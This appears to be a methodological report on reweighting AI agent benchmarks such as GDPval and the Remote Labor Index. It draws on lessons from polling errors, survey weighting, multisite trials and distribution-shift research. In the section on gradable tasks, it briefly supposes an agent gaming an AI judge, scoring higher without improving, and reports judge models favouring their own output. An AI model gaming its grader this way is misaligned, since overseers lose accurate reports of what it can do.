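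Two benchmarks of economic work use human judges instead of automatic grading, and their results are very different. OpenAI built GDPval around occupations in the sectors that contribute most to US GDP. The Remote Labor Index consists of freelance projects, including 3D modelling, architecture, graphic design, video, audio, data analysis and web applications, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

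| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Where the tasks come from | 44 occupations in large sectors of the economy | 23 domains of online freelance work |
| Size | 220 tasks in the public set | 240 projects |
| Grading | Professionals compare the agent's work with an expert's | Evaluators compare the agent's work with a paid professional's |
| What counts as success | As good as the expert's work, or better | As good as the professional's work, or better |
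| GPT-5's score in autumn 2025 | About 40% | 1.7% |

GPT-5 gives the best comparison because testers ran it on both benchmarks within a few weeks. Scores on the index have risen quickly since. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025, and the Center for AI Safety later measured 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, dates these results to July and gives 16.1% for Fable 5. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The July agents had better scaffolds than the earlier ones, so the models account for only part of the rise up to July.

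GPT-5 succeeded on four of the index's 240 projects (1.7%), which limits how much of its 38-point gap could come from the mix of domains. The 23 domains average about ten projects each. If all four successes fell in one domain of ten projects, GPT-5's success rate there would be 40%, and reweighting would match its GDPval score only if that domain got all the weight. If the successes were spread over two or more domains of that size, no set of domain weights could match it.

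Reweighting GDPval to match the index's mix of tasks also fails. The two overlap slightly, since GDPval includes film and video editors and audio technicians, but its public set has only five tasks per occupation and none for much of the index's design work. For reweighting to lower GPT-5's average from 40% to 1.7%, the model would have to fail nearly every task in the occupations that received weight.

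So most of the gap in 2025 must come from differences between tasks that share a domain label. Freelance projects run from a client's brief to finished files, often in formats such as video or 3D models, while a GDPval task comes with its materials prepared. Epoch AI's Brand and Burnham reviewed benchmarks of this type in February 2026. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, they expected scores to track economic usefulness but judged the tasks too self-contained to indicate full automation. The two benchmarks also use different judges and compare AI output with different human work, so a score of "as good as a professional" may be harder to earn on one than the other.

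The mix of tasks can explain more now that scores have risen. An agent that scores 41.3% has completed about 99 of the 240 projects, and its success rate could range from near zero in some domains to near 100% in others. An analyst with the results for each domain could check this, but with ten projects in a domain, a success rate of 50% has a standard error of 16 percentage points.

Some benchmarks differ in what they are meant to measure. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call it a mistake to choose domains by share of GDP or from O\*NET, because AI's effects are so uneven across the economy. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design, cybersecurity and AI research. That choice is sensible for comparing expensive models, but not for estimating how much of the economy's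 work agents can do, because that estimate has to include the omitted industries.

### Why the bias can go either way

Skills often transfer. An agent that learns to plan, use tools and correct its mistakes on programming tasks may use the same skills in a legal search that no program can grade. Let Δ be the gain on gradable tasks, τ the fraction of that gain that carries over to the rest, and u the share of the target stratum that isn't gradable. The real gain in the stratum is

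Δ × [1 − u(1 − τ)]

With Δ at 20 points, u at 60% and τ at one quarter, this gives the 11 points in the earlier example. If the skills transfer fully, τ is 1 and the real gain is the full 20 points. The estimate would then still be too high, but its error would stop growing.

METR's data on software aren't precise enough to determine how large τ is. Approval by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than automatic scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that were the best of their time, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. That result is compatible with both full transfer and very little transfer.

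Other evidence favours substantial transfer. In Mertens and colleagues' study of office tasks, where people judged the answers, newer models improved by similar amounts in most job families. Epoch AI's researchers tested agents on the strategy game Slay the Spire and its sequel, which came out this year and about which the models had less information. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 17% of runs at the original's hardest setting and 35% at the sequel's. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the higher win rate doesn't mean that Astra plays it better, but a model that had only memorised the first game would have done badly at the second. Games can be scored without a human judge, so this result is weak evidence about work that needs one.

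An untested domain may also be easier than the tested ones. In Mertens and colleagues' study, models did better on written repair tasks than on computing tasks, although developers have surely trained them more on code. If the agent in the first example completed 90% of the ungradable tasks instead of 40%, its true success rate in the stratum would be 86%, so the benchmark's 80% would be too low.

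Benchmark builders add another bias towards low scores. The METR researcher said that they, like most benchmark developers, mostly build tasks that models can't yet do but may manage in one or two years. Deliberately selecting tasks by expected results in this way makes a new benchmark harder than ordinary work of the same kind. Training on similar tasks can then raise benchmark scores more than it improves ordinary work. An agent might complete 10% of a new benchmark's tasks when it could do 40% of comparable office work, and a successor two years later might complete 90% of the benchmark but only 70% of the office work. The benchmark would first understate the agents' ability by 30 points and then overstate it by 20, so it would show a gain of 80 points when the real gain was 30. A benchmark's age is therefore worth recording, even though it isn't a feature of the work.

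The boundary between gradable and other tasks may also move. METR notes that if language models can judge subjective work reliably, developers can train on that work too, and the gap should narrow. The evidence on their reliability is discouraging so far, since Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. An agent trained with such a judge could learn to score higher without getting better at the job. METR also considers whether documentation and tidy code might matter less once agents maintain the software, which would lower the standard the target requires. It thinks this somewhat unlikely, because both are useful in any large project.

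### When developers respond to published weights

So far the developer has trained on gradable tasks because they are convenient. If a respected organisation published a reweighted score, developers would have a reason to train on whatever raised that score fastest. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) analyses this as a principal-agent problem, in which one party sets the rewards and another decides where to put its effort. The benchmark's publisher chooses how much each test item counts, and the developer then chooses what to improve.

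In this model, the harm from badly chosen weights depends on three properties of each item: how closely it matches what society values, how much a developer can improve results on it with a little more effort, and how much those results vary. Benchmarks usually count every item equally, regardless of these properties.

Even accurate weights can misdirect effort. Suppose a laboratory's work is 40% engineering and 60% research judgment, and someone publishes a benchmark score with those weights. A developer can spend its training budget on engineering, which would raise success on the benchmark's engineering tasks by 20 points, or on judgment, which would raise success on its judgment tasks by 10. The engineering tasks are all gradable, so as before only 11 of the 20 points carry over to the laboratory's engineering work as a whole. All 10 points carry over for judgment, because the judgment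 tasks represent that work well.

| Where the developer spends its budget | Rise in published score | Rise in success on the laboratory's work |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 0.4 × 20 = 8.0 points | 0.4 × 11 = 4.4 points |
| Research judgment | 0.6 × 10 = 6.0 points | 0.6 × 10 = 6.0 points |

The developer trains on engineering because that raises the score more, although training on judgment would have helped the laboratory more. The published score then rises by 8 points, while the agent's real success rate rises by 4.4 points.

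The publisher could change the developer's choice by cutting the weight on engineering to 30%. Engineering would then add 6 points to the score, and judgment would add 7. But the score would no longer estimate success on the laboratory's work, which is still 40% engineering. Weights that give developers good incentives can therefore differ from those that give an accurate estimate, and a publisher who wants both needs two scores.

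Haupt and colleagues used their theory to audit OLMES, a standard set of test questions for language models. They measured social value with WORKBank, the survey of which job tasks workers want to hand to AI, and measured improvability and variance with families of small research models. The audit identified questions that are worse than others in the set on these measures. OLMES questions are very different from agent tasks that take hours, and a different view of what society values would change the ranking. Someone auditing an agent benchmark would need to know how much extra training raises success on each kind of task, which developers know much better than outsiders do.

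Keeping the tasks secret would stop developers from training on them, but developers could still use published weights to choose which kinds of task to train on. An analyst can avoid this for a time by applying new weights to models that finished training before the weights were published.

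## How weighting has failed in surveys and elections

Analysts who reweight a benchmark score rarely learn how wrong the result was, but pollsters, who weight their samples by age, sex, region and other features, can check their estimates against every election result. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), a professional body for pollsters, set up committees to review the US polls of 2016, 2020 and 2024. The committees measured the error in the margin between the two leading candidates. If a poll shows a candidate 5 points ahead and she wins by 2, its error is 3 points.

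### 2016: a missing feature

Polls in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin put Hillary Clinton narrowly ahead of Donald Trump in the 2016 presidential election, but Trump won all three. *An Evaluation of 2016 Election Polls in the United States* (Kennedy, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2017) found that late state polls overstated Clinton's margin by 3.0 points on average, and by 6.5 in Wisconsin. National polls overstated her national margin by only 1.3 points.

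One cause was that many state pollsters didn't weight by education. College graduates are more likely to answer surveys, and in 2016 they were more likely to support Clinton. Only 18% of the final polls in Michigan and 27% in Wisconsin weighted by education, compared with 52% of national polls. These figures assume that pollsters who didn't disclose their weights left education out. Many state pollsters drew their samples from voter registration lists, which don't record education, and some never asked respondents about it.

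The University of New Hampshire weighted its final poll by age, sex and region, and had Clinton 11 points ahead in a state she won by 0.4. Weighting by education as well would have produced a tie. A Michigan State University poll had her 17 points ahead in Michigan, which she lost by 0.2, and weighting by education would have cut that lead only to 10 points. Most of the Michigan State interviews took place before mid-October, too early to pick up a late shift to Trump. In Wisconsin, about 13% of voters decided in the final week and favoured Trump by about 30 points, which added roughly 4 points to his margin in the state. Weighting by education also made less difference to online polls. Among five online pollsters, the two that didn't weight by education were about as accurate as the three that did.

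Leaving education out of the weighting had done little harm in earlier elections. In 2012, the most and least educated voters both favoured Barack Obama, so having too many people with postgraduate degrees in a sample made up for having too few who had left education early. In 2016, support for Clinton rose steadily with education. In the formula for an omitted feature, (q\* − q) × (p₀ − p₁), the first bracket had been large for years, but the error stayed small because the second was close to zero until 2016.

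An agent estimate can go wrong in the same way. Suppose this year's agents do equally badly on clear and vague instructions, and an analyst concludes that clarity isn't worth recording. If next year's agents improve only on clear instructions, weights that ignore clarity will overstate their success in an office where most requests are vague. An analyst therefore has to recheck which features matter for each generation of agents.

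Weighting can also add error to an accurate estimate. The raw answers to a CNN poll in Florida matched the election result almost exactly. Weighting raised Black voters from 10% of the sample to 14% to reflect higher expected turnout, and the published margin was about 3 points too favourable to Clinton. An analyst would make the same mistake by weighting agent results using a staff survey taken before the staff handed half their coding to AI.

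### 2020: an error within groups

By 2020, most pollsters weighted by education. *Task Force on 2020 Pre-Election Polling* (Clinton, Agiesta and colleagues, 2021) found that 92% of late state polls with published weighting details adjusted for it. The polls still overstated Joe Biden's margin over Trump by 4.3 points in the states and 3.9 nationally. The national error was the largest since 1980, according to *Pre-election polls in 2020 had the largest errors in 40 years* (2021).

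The committee ruled out several explanations. Few voters were undecided near the end of the campaign, and those who decided in the last week split evenly. Trump supporters probably weren't hiding their views from interviewers, because online polls had the same problem and the error was larger, at 6.0 points, in races for senator and governor, where Trump wasn't a candidate.

Clinton and colleagues then reweighted the polls to match the actual result, to see which groups the samples had lacked. The shares of age, race and education groups barely changed, but the shares of Republicans and 2016 Trump voters had to rise above any reasonable estimate of their true size.

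A likely explanation is that the Republicans who answered polls differed from those who didn't. Suppose Republicans are half of the electorate and 94% of them vote for Trump, but only 90% of the Republicans who answer polls do. A poll with the right proportion of Republicans would still put Trump's share 2 points too low and his margin 4 points too low, which is about the size of the real error. The committee couldn't confirm this, because nobody knows how the people who refused to answer voted.

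The poll respondents were not exchangeable with other people in their stratum, just as a benchmark's legal tasks are not exchangeable with other legal tasks when its builders choose the ones that are easiest to mark. Averaging several benchmarks may not help. Polls erred in Biden's favour whether they were done by phone or online, and whether they sampled from voter lists or random phone numbers, so averaging them left most of the error in place. Benchmarks will also share an error if their builders all avoid the same kinds of task.

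The polls were least accurate in states where the people they missed were most common. The average error was 5.3 points in states that Trump had won comfortably in 2016, and 3.5 in states he had lost comfortably. Likewise, an analyst using a mostly programming benchmark should expect a larger error when estimating success on management work than on software work.

### 2024: weighting by past votes

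For the 2024 elections, more pollsters weighted by party or by how people had voted in 2020, and used more detailed models of who would turn out. In *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling*, Pasek, Mercer and colleagues (2025) compared the results of that year's polls for president, Congress and governor with those of earlier years.

| Election | Average error on the margin, in either direction | Average overstatement of the Democratic margin |
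|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5.2 points | 3.1 points |
| 2020 | 5.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 2024 | 3.3 points | 2.7 points |

The polls improved in 2024, but they overstated the Democratic margin for the third presidential election in a row. In the 2018 and 2022 midterms, the average error in either party's favour was under one point. A pollster who tested a method only on midterms could have concluded that it was unbiased.

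Pasek and colleagues also reweighted the raw answers from more than 50 polls. Unweighted, the samples overstated the Democratic margin by 8.6 points on average. Weighting by demographics reduced the error to 5.5 points, and adding the 2020 vote, for polls that had recorded it, reduced it to 3.4 points, about two fifths of the unweighted error.

Weighting also made the polls agree with each other more. In closely contested states, the typical spread between presidential polls fell from 3.3 points in 2020 to 2.3 in 2024. The committee looked for signs that pollsters had adjusted their figures to match their competitors' and found none, so the polls most likely agreed because pollsters used similar methods. Agreement that comes from similar methods is weak evidence of accuracy. If three analysts reweight agent results by domain and length and all get 55%, they may all have left out the same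 feature.

For agents, the closest equivalent of a past vote is an earlier agent's result on the same task. Suppose that in some stratum, last year's agent completed 60% of the benchmark's tasks but only 40% of a laboratory's tasks. This year's agent completes 90% of the benchmark tasks that the old agent completed and 50% of the others, for an average of 74%. Weighting the tasks so that the old agent's success rate matches the laboratory's 40% lowers the estimate to 66%. But if the new agent completes 90% of the laboratory tasks that the old agent completed and only 30% of the others, its true success rate there is 54%, and the weighting has removed 8 points of a 20-point error.

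Weighting a poll to match the 2020 electorate can also miss people who didn't vote that year. Those people leaned Republican in 2024, and polls underestimated how many of them would vote. Relying on last year's agent would have a similar weakness, because there is no record of how it did on kinds of work that are new this year.

Published polls that used past-vote weighting in 2024 weren't consistently more accurate than those that didn't, so it isn't clear how much of that year's improvement came from the method. Polls that agreed on the overall result disagreed about particular groups. Some had Kamala Harris 25 points ahead among Hispanic voters, while others had her behind. An accurate overall estimate is therefore poor evidence that a benchmark's success rates in each stratum are right.

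### A quarter of a million answers

In spring 2021, two large surveys asked American adults whether they had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. The Delphi-Facebook survey invited Facebook users and received about 250,000 responses a week. It weighted responses by age, sex and state, but not by education or race. The US Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey contacted people by text message and email, received about 75,000 responses per round, and weighted by education and race as well.

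Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues compared the Delphi-Facebook and Household Pulse surveys with official vaccination counts in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (2021). By May, Delphi-Facebook overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points and Household Pulse by 14. An Axios-Ipsos poll with only about 1,000 responses a week, from a panel recruited by post, was much closer.

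Education and race can't be the whole explanation, since Household Pulse adjusted for both. Neither large survey weighted by political party or by whether people lived in a city or the countryside, both of which were related to vaccination. People who agree to answer a government or health survey may also trust official advice more than those who decline, and no census measures that trust.

### Meng's identity

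Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived a formula that explains how such a large sample can be so wrong. Let R be 1 for people in the sample and 0 for everyone else, and let G be the outcome, such as 1 for a vaccinated person and 0 for an unvaccinated one. The sample average is the population average of R × G divided by the population average of R. Subtracting the true average of G leaves

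error = Cov(R, G) / f

where f is the share of the population in the sample. The covariance equals ρ × √(f(1 − f)) × σ, where ρ is the correlation between R and G across the whole population and σ is the standard deviation of G. The error is therefore

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

This is an identity, so it holds for every sample, random or not, as long as people's answers are accurate. ρ measures how strongly the outcome is related to being included in the sample, and in a random sample it differs from zero only by chance.

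Delphi-Facebook collected about 250,000 responses a week from a population of about 255 million US adults, so f is about 0.001 and the middle term is 32. About 60% of adults had received a dose by mid-May, which makes σ 0.49. Ignoring differences in the weights, a correlation of only 0.011 is then enough to produce an error of 0.17. A random sample of about eight people would have a typical error of the same size. Bradley and colleagues likewise concluded that a week of responses could be no more accurate than a random sample of ten.

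Meng found an even smaller correlation, about −0.005, between supporting Trump and saying so in a large 2016 election survey. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, give an estimate about as accurate as one from a random sample of 400.

The same calculation shows why adding more tasks of the same kind to a benchmark doesn't help. Suppose a stratum of the target contains 100,000 tasks and an agent can complete half of them. The benchmark builder takes 200 tasks from that stratum, favouring ones a computer can mark, and the agent completes 70% of them. The builder then expands the benchmark to 2,000 tasks, chosen in the same way.

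| | 200 tasks | 2,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| √((1 − f) / f) | 22.3 | 7.0 |
| Correlation ρ | 0.018 | 0.057 |
| Standard deviation σ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Error (product of the three) | 20 points | 20 points |
| Usual 95% margin of error | ±6 points | ±2 points |

The larger benchmark cuts the middle term to about a third, but the correlation roughly triples because the builder has applied the same preference to more tasks. Each benchmark is about as accurate as a random sample of six tasks from the stratum. Only the published interval changes, narrowing around the wrong number from 64–76% to 68–72%, which Meng calls the big data paradox.

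Weighting changes two of the terms. The correlation is now between the outcome and each task's weight, with tasks outside the benchmark given a weight of zero. The middle term becomes √((1 − f + V) / f), where V is the variance of the weights after scaling them to average 1. In the worked example of an AI laboratory, the mean squared weight was 1.54, so V is 0.54 and the middle term grows by about 24%. Those weights reduce the error only if they cut the correlation by more than about a fifth. Weights that differ only between strata don't change the error within each stratum.

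Nobody can calculate ρ from the sample alone, because R is 1 for everything in it. Once an election reveals the error, pollsters can calculate ρ from it, and Meng suggests using that value as a starting point for the next election.

### Where regression and weighting worked

Multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP), which combines a regression with population shares, has produced good forecasts from very unrepresentative samples. For 45 days before the 2012 presidential election, researchers ran a daily poll on Microsoft's Xbox (Messy Matters, *Forecasting Elections with Dirty Data*). About 93% of the respondents were men, and nearly two thirds were under 30. In *Forecasting with nonrepresentative polls*, Wang, Rothschild and colleagues (2013) used MRP to produce estimates in line with those that leading poll analysts made by combining hundreds of conventional polls.

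The Xbox poll also recorded party affiliation. Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) found that much of the apparent movement in the polls came from changes in how readily Democrats and Republicans answered, and little came from people changing their minds. Agent scores can shift similarly when testers add or drop tasks between releases.

MRP would also have helped in 2016. In *Predicting 2016 State Election Results with a National Tracking Poll and MRP*, Kiewiet de Jonge and Langer (2017) applied it to 9,485 interviews from a national poll and picked the right winner everywhere except Michigan. They weighted by education, using census estimates of each group's size in each state. They published the analysis after the election, so it is weaker evidence than a forecast.

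Before the 2017 general election, the British pollster YouGov published a forecast that applied MRP to tens of thousands of interviews. It predicted that the Conservatives would lose their majority and win 302 seats, and they won 317. Most commentators had expected them to gain seats.

The method was less consistent in 2024. On the same day in June, two British pollsters published MRP forecasts that gave the Conservatives 53 and 155 seats, and the party won 121. Small differences in vote share can decide many seats, and the pollsters had made different choices about undecided voters and how much constituencies vary. Two analysts with the same agent results and target shares could also produce quite different estimates for strata with few results, because those estimates depend mostly on the regression.

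The political scientists Matthew Buttice and Benjamin Highton tested MRP in 2013 on many survey questions, using samples the size of a typical national poll. Its accuracy varied widely from question to question. It did poorly when the available facts about each state were poor predictors of opinion, or when opinion varied little between states compared with within them. For agents, MRP should likewise do poorly if the recorded features of a stratum are poor predictors of how hard its tasks are.

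In *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling*, Cerina and Duch attribute recent successes with unrepresentative samples to high-quality data, large samples or both. The Xbox researchers had hundreds of thousands of respondents and knew how each had voted in 2008, while METR's collection has only 228 tasks.

Agent evaluation also lacks a good equivalent of the census. Pollsters can look up how many women over 65 without a degree live in Ohio, but analysts reweighting benchmark results have only rough estimates of the mix of tasks in the economy and no published figures for the mix at any AI laboratory.

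The most serious problem is that analysts who reweight benchmark results have no regular check on their estimates. The New Hampshire pollster had used the same weights successfully for several elections, and learned that they no longer worked only because the state counted its votes. No official count shows what share of an office's or a laboratory's tasks an agent can complete, so an analyst could use faulty weights for years without finding out.

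## How carrying results over has failed in trials and machine learning

Like pollsters, researchers who run the same experiment in many places can check a reweighted estimate against an actual result. They predict the result in one place from the results elsewhere, then compare the two. Machine-learning researchers can do the same when they have outcomes for two populations. These checks have revealed several kinds of error that could also affect estimates of agent capability.

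### Energy reports and unusual early sites

Opower, a US company, mails "Home Energy Reports" to households on behalf of electricity utilities. Each report compares a household's electricity use with its neighbours' and suggests ways to use less. The utilities choose at random which households get the reports, so comparing households that get them with those that don't shows how much electricity the reports save. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) used 111 of these trials, covering 8.6 million households, to test whether the early results carried over to later sites.

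Allcott had detailed data on about 508,000 households at the first ten sites, where the reports cut electricity use by 1.7% on average. Allcott considered 12 household features and used those that clearly changed the effect, such as electric heating, to predict the average effect at the 101 later sites. Regression overestimated it by 0.64 percentage points, and reweighting the households to match the later sites' average features overestimated it by 0.40 points. Both errors are large compared with the average effect of 1.31% across all 111 sites. The predictions for individual sites were also uncorrelated with the actual effects.

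The main cause was which utilities joined first. Utilities in richer and more environmentalist areas were more likely to join early, and their customers responded more to the reports. Investor-owned utilities, whose customers responded less, tended to join later. Utilities also often started with their heaviest users, who had the most to save. When a utility extended the programme to another group of customers, the effect was on average 0.09 points smaller than in the previous group. According to Allcott, very little of the selection between utilities came from deliberately seeking the largest effects, because nobody knew in advance where the reports would work best.

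Chance is unlikely to explain these errors. Effects varied between sites with a standard deviation of 0.45 points, so the average of ten randomly chosen sites would have a standard error of about 0.14 points. The actual errors were roughly three to four and a half times as large. Data on half a million households made the estimate for those ten sites precise, but did not reduce the uncertainty from having only ten sites.

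Household features couldn't correct for differences between utilities. Adding utility features, such as ownership and size, explained just under a third of the decline in effects from earlier to later sites. *From Local to Global* also found that features of places mattered more than features of individuals. It used more than 100 repetitions of a natural experiment on how the sexes of a family's children affect later births and parents' work. But an analyst with results from only ten sites can't reliably estimate the effects of many site features.

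For agents, the equivalent of a site is a field of work or an employer. Builders have little reason to write a benchmark for a field where every agent scores zero, so benchmarks tend to come first in fields where AI already does fairly well. Suppose benchmarks cover five of 20 fields of office work, the five where agents looked most promising. On clear two-hour tasks, an agent succeeds 70% of the time in those five fields and 50% of the time in the other 15. Reweighting by clarity and length gives 70% for such tasks, but the true average across all 20 fields is 55%.

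Employers who let testers in may be unusual too, for example because they keep tidy digital records. Allcott describes a similar problem in medicine. Two large trials of an operation on the carotid artery in the neck accepted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. Use of the operation nearly doubled after the trials, but death rates were significantly higher at hospitals that hadn't taken part. Likewise, agent testers are often better at setting up agents than the businesses that later buy them.

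Allcott concludes that the only guaranteed solutions are to test at every site or to choose sites at random. A benchmark builder could likewise draw occupations at random from O\*NET before finding out how well agents do in them.

### Job training and recent work

Adjustment has sometimes worked. *Predicting the efficacy of future training programs using past experiences* (Hotz, Imbens and Mortimer, 2005) studied four US job training programmes from the 1980s, in San Diego, Arkansas, Baltimore and Virginia. Each programme randomly assigned people on welfare to receive training or not.

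To predict what untrained women in San Diego would earn, Hotz and colleagues matched each of them to the most similar untrained woman at the other three sites. The matching used 12 features, including education, number of children and earnings in each of the previous four quarters. They then used a regression to adjust for remaining differences and for local employment and pay. They did the same for the other sites, separating women who had worked in the past year from those who hadn't.

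The table gives the size of each error in untrained women's predicted first-year earnings. Each percentage is the size of the error relative to the average earnings of all women in the same group.

| Site | Women with recent work | Women without recent work |
|---|---|---|
| San Diego | $181 (5%) | $285 (28%) |
| Baltimore | $108 (4%) | $523 (83%) |
| Virginia | $130 (5%) | $478 (56%) |
| Arkansas | $741 (36%) | $678 (219%) |

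The predictions for women with recent work were good except in Arkansas, where the sample had only 125 such women. But the $181 error has a standard error of about $300, so the method could be off by several hundred dollars. Training itself raised San Diego women's first-year earnings by only about $300, so a prediction could be close enough to judge earnings but too rough to judge whether training was worthwhile.

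Three choices by Hotz and colleagues probably helped more than the long list of features. First, they excluded men, women without children and women with children under six, because some sites had few or none of them. Second, they combined sites, which made close matches easier to find. Using Arkansas alone to predict earnings for San Diego women who had worked recently gave an error of $1,278, compared with $181 using all three sites. Third, they separated women who had worked recently from those who had not. After that, further adjustment made little difference, and the San Diego error for women who had worked recently was $136 with no adjustment.

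A woman who hadn't worked in the past year had four quarters of zero earnings, whether she had just missed getting a job or had been out of work for ten years. Matching on past earnings can't separate these cases. Tasks that every earlier agent failed present the same problem. Suppose last year's agents scored zero on two groups of tasks, one slightly too long for them and one requiring knowledge they couldn't get. A new agent might complete half of the first group and almost none of the second. Predictions should be more reliable for kinds of task that earlier agents sometimes completed.

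Hotz and colleagues also checked their predictions for untrained and trained women separately. The untrained women received no services at any site, so a bad prediction for them pointed to differences in the people or the local economy, not in the training. An evaluator could run one older agent, with the same tools, on both benchmark tasks and office tasks. If its success rates on the two sets differ within a stratum, the tasks differ. If its rates match but a newer agent's don't, the cause may be something about the newer agent, such as training on tasks like the benchmark's.

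*The Long-Term Gains from GAIN*, a later study of California's GAIN welfare-to-work programme by Hotz, Imbens and Klerman, also found such methods promising for carrying results between places. Allcott points out that analyses attributing differences between GAIN sites to one feature of the training must assume that no unmeasured difference also changed the training's effect.

### Widening the interval

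Psychologists have repeated the same experiments at many sites, keeping the methods as similar as they could. *Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) analyses two such projects, with 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. For each pair of sites that tested the same hypothesis, it uses the full data from one site to predict the result at the other, where it uses only the participants' features. These features include age, gender, education, income and political views.

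Jin and colleagues calculated 95% intervals, but these contained the actual result less than 95% of the time, with or without adjustment for the features, and even with a doubly robust estimator. Adjustment sometimes made the intervals less reliable because it understated the remaining uncertainty. They also cite welfare-to-work experiments in which differences in participants' features explained less than 10% of the differences between sites.

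The recorded features were more useful for estimating how large the remaining error might be. Jin and colleagues calculated D, a measure of the recorded difference between two sites. For each feature, they divided the gap between the sites' averages by the feature's standard deviation. They then squared these numbers, averaged them and took the square root. They also measured the error left after adjustment, dividing it by s, the standard deviation of the part of the outcome that the features don't explain.

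In most pairs of sites, this remaining error was no larger than D. That suggests a simple interval:

adjusted estimate ± D × s

In most cases, intervals of this kind contained the actual result about 95% of the time. They were also much narrower than intervals based on the worst possible unrecorded difference.

Jin and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which many small, random changes make two populations differ. These changes should affect unrecorded features about as much as recorded ones, so a large difference in the recorded features suggests that the unrecorded ones differ a lot too.

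The worked example of an AI laboratory shows what this would do to an agent estimate. If the only recorded feature is which of k strata a task belongs to, and we allow for the fact that the shares add up to one, then

D = √(V / (k − 1))

where V is the variance of the scaled task weights, 0.54 in that example. With three tested strata, D is 0.52. The agent's results vary within strata with a standard deviation of 0.42. Multiplying the two gives 0.22, so the estimate for the covered work is 57% ± 22 points, or roughly 35% to 79%. The interval for sampling error alone was 49% to 64%.

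Suppose another laboratory's covered work is 60% software, 25% running experiments and 15% research judgment, much closer to the benchmark's 70%, 20% and 10%. The estimate is 66%, D is only 0.16, and the interval is about 59% to 73%. The interval is wider when the target mix is less like the benchmark's, even if both estimates use the same 200 tasks.

Three strata allow only two independent comparisons, so D could be small by chance. Recording more features would make D more stable, as long as the analyst chooses them before seeing the interval's width.

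A more serious problem is that benchmarks differ systematically from ordinary work. Jin and colleagues limit their findings to sites that tried to do the same thing, and warn that the pattern may not hold if, for example, one study recruits students and another only middle-aged people. Benchmark builders deliberately prefer tasks that a computer can mark, so the unrecorded differences may be larger than the recorded ones and mostly in one direction. The wider interval reflects the uncertainty better than one that counts only sampling error, but an analyst should treat its width as a rough minimum.

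Jin and colleagues also used results from other hypotheses at the same sites to learn how large the remaining error usually was compared with D. An employer that had tested several earlier agents on both benchmark tasks and its own tasks could do the same. The laboratory's margin would shrink from 22 points to 11 if the remaining error had usually been at most half of D, and grow to 44 if it had usually been up to twice D.

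### When the same features predict different results

Exchangeability fails when tasks with the same recorded features have different success rates in the benchmark and the target. Suppose an agent completes 80% of clear tasks and 40% of vague ones in a benchmark, but 50% and 20% in an office, where employees leave out more information. If half of the office's tasks are vague, the reweighted estimate is 60%, but the true success rate is 35%.

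In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 86,000 model configurations on five datasets of tabular data, including US census records. Each row of such a table might list a person's age, education and other features, from which a model predicts an outcome such as income. They found that changes in the relation between features and outcome were the most common kind of shift.

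In their slides, Liu and colleagues report 169 pairs of populations in which a model trained on one did significantly worse on the other. In 80% of these pairs, the main cause was a change in the relation between features and outcome. The 80% applies only to pairs with a significant drop, but those are the cases where analysts are most likely to need a correction. Reweighting alone would leave most of the loss in place.

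Liu and colleagues expect these changes when important factors are missing from the data. A table of agent tasks that records only domain and length leaves out a lot, so it is probably at least as vulnerable to these changes as a census table.

The ranking of models can also change. Liu and colleagues found that models' performance in the two populations was correlated only when the shift was mainly in the mix of features. The agent with the best reweighted score could therefore still not be the best one for an employer's tasks.

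An analyst who has some results from the target can work out how much of a drop comes from each cause. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) develops a method for this and tries it on models that predict from census data whether someone has a job. A simple version works for the office example. If 20% of the benchmark's tasks are vague, the agent's average success rate is 72% on the benchmark, compared with 35% in the office. Reweighting the benchmark results to the office's mix lowers the 72% to 60%, so the mix accounts for 12 points of the drop. The other 25 points come from lower success on tasks with the same label.

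The split helps the analyst decide what to do next. If the different task mix causes most of the drop, reweighting is enough. If lower success within strata causes most of it, the analyst needs to record a missing feature, such as how much background knowledge a task requires, or collect more results from the office.

### Matching on a noisy measure

Even the right feature can mislead if people measure it with error. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built ImageNet-v2, a new test set of labelled photographs for ImageNet, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it than on the original test set.

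Recht and colleagues had tried to make the two sets equally hard. They showed each image to about ten people and recorded its selection frequency, the share who agreed that the image matched its label. They then chose new images so that the spread of selection frequencies matched ImageNet's. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that this matching caused most of the drop.

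The new images came from a pool of candidates that were probably less clear, on average, than ImageNet's. With only ten people judging, an unclear image sometimes gets a high score by luck, and the pool contained so many unclear images that a good share of its high scorers were lucky. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping fair coins ten times each and keeping those that land heads every time. The kept coins have the same record as two-headed coins, but they will land tails half the time on later flips.

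They showed both sets of images to 40 new people per image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNet-v2. In the original measurements, ImageNet-v2 had scored slightly higher, at 73% to ImageNet's 71%. Recht and colleagues couldn't have found the problem by checking those averages, because they had chosen the images using the same scores, which were too high by chance.

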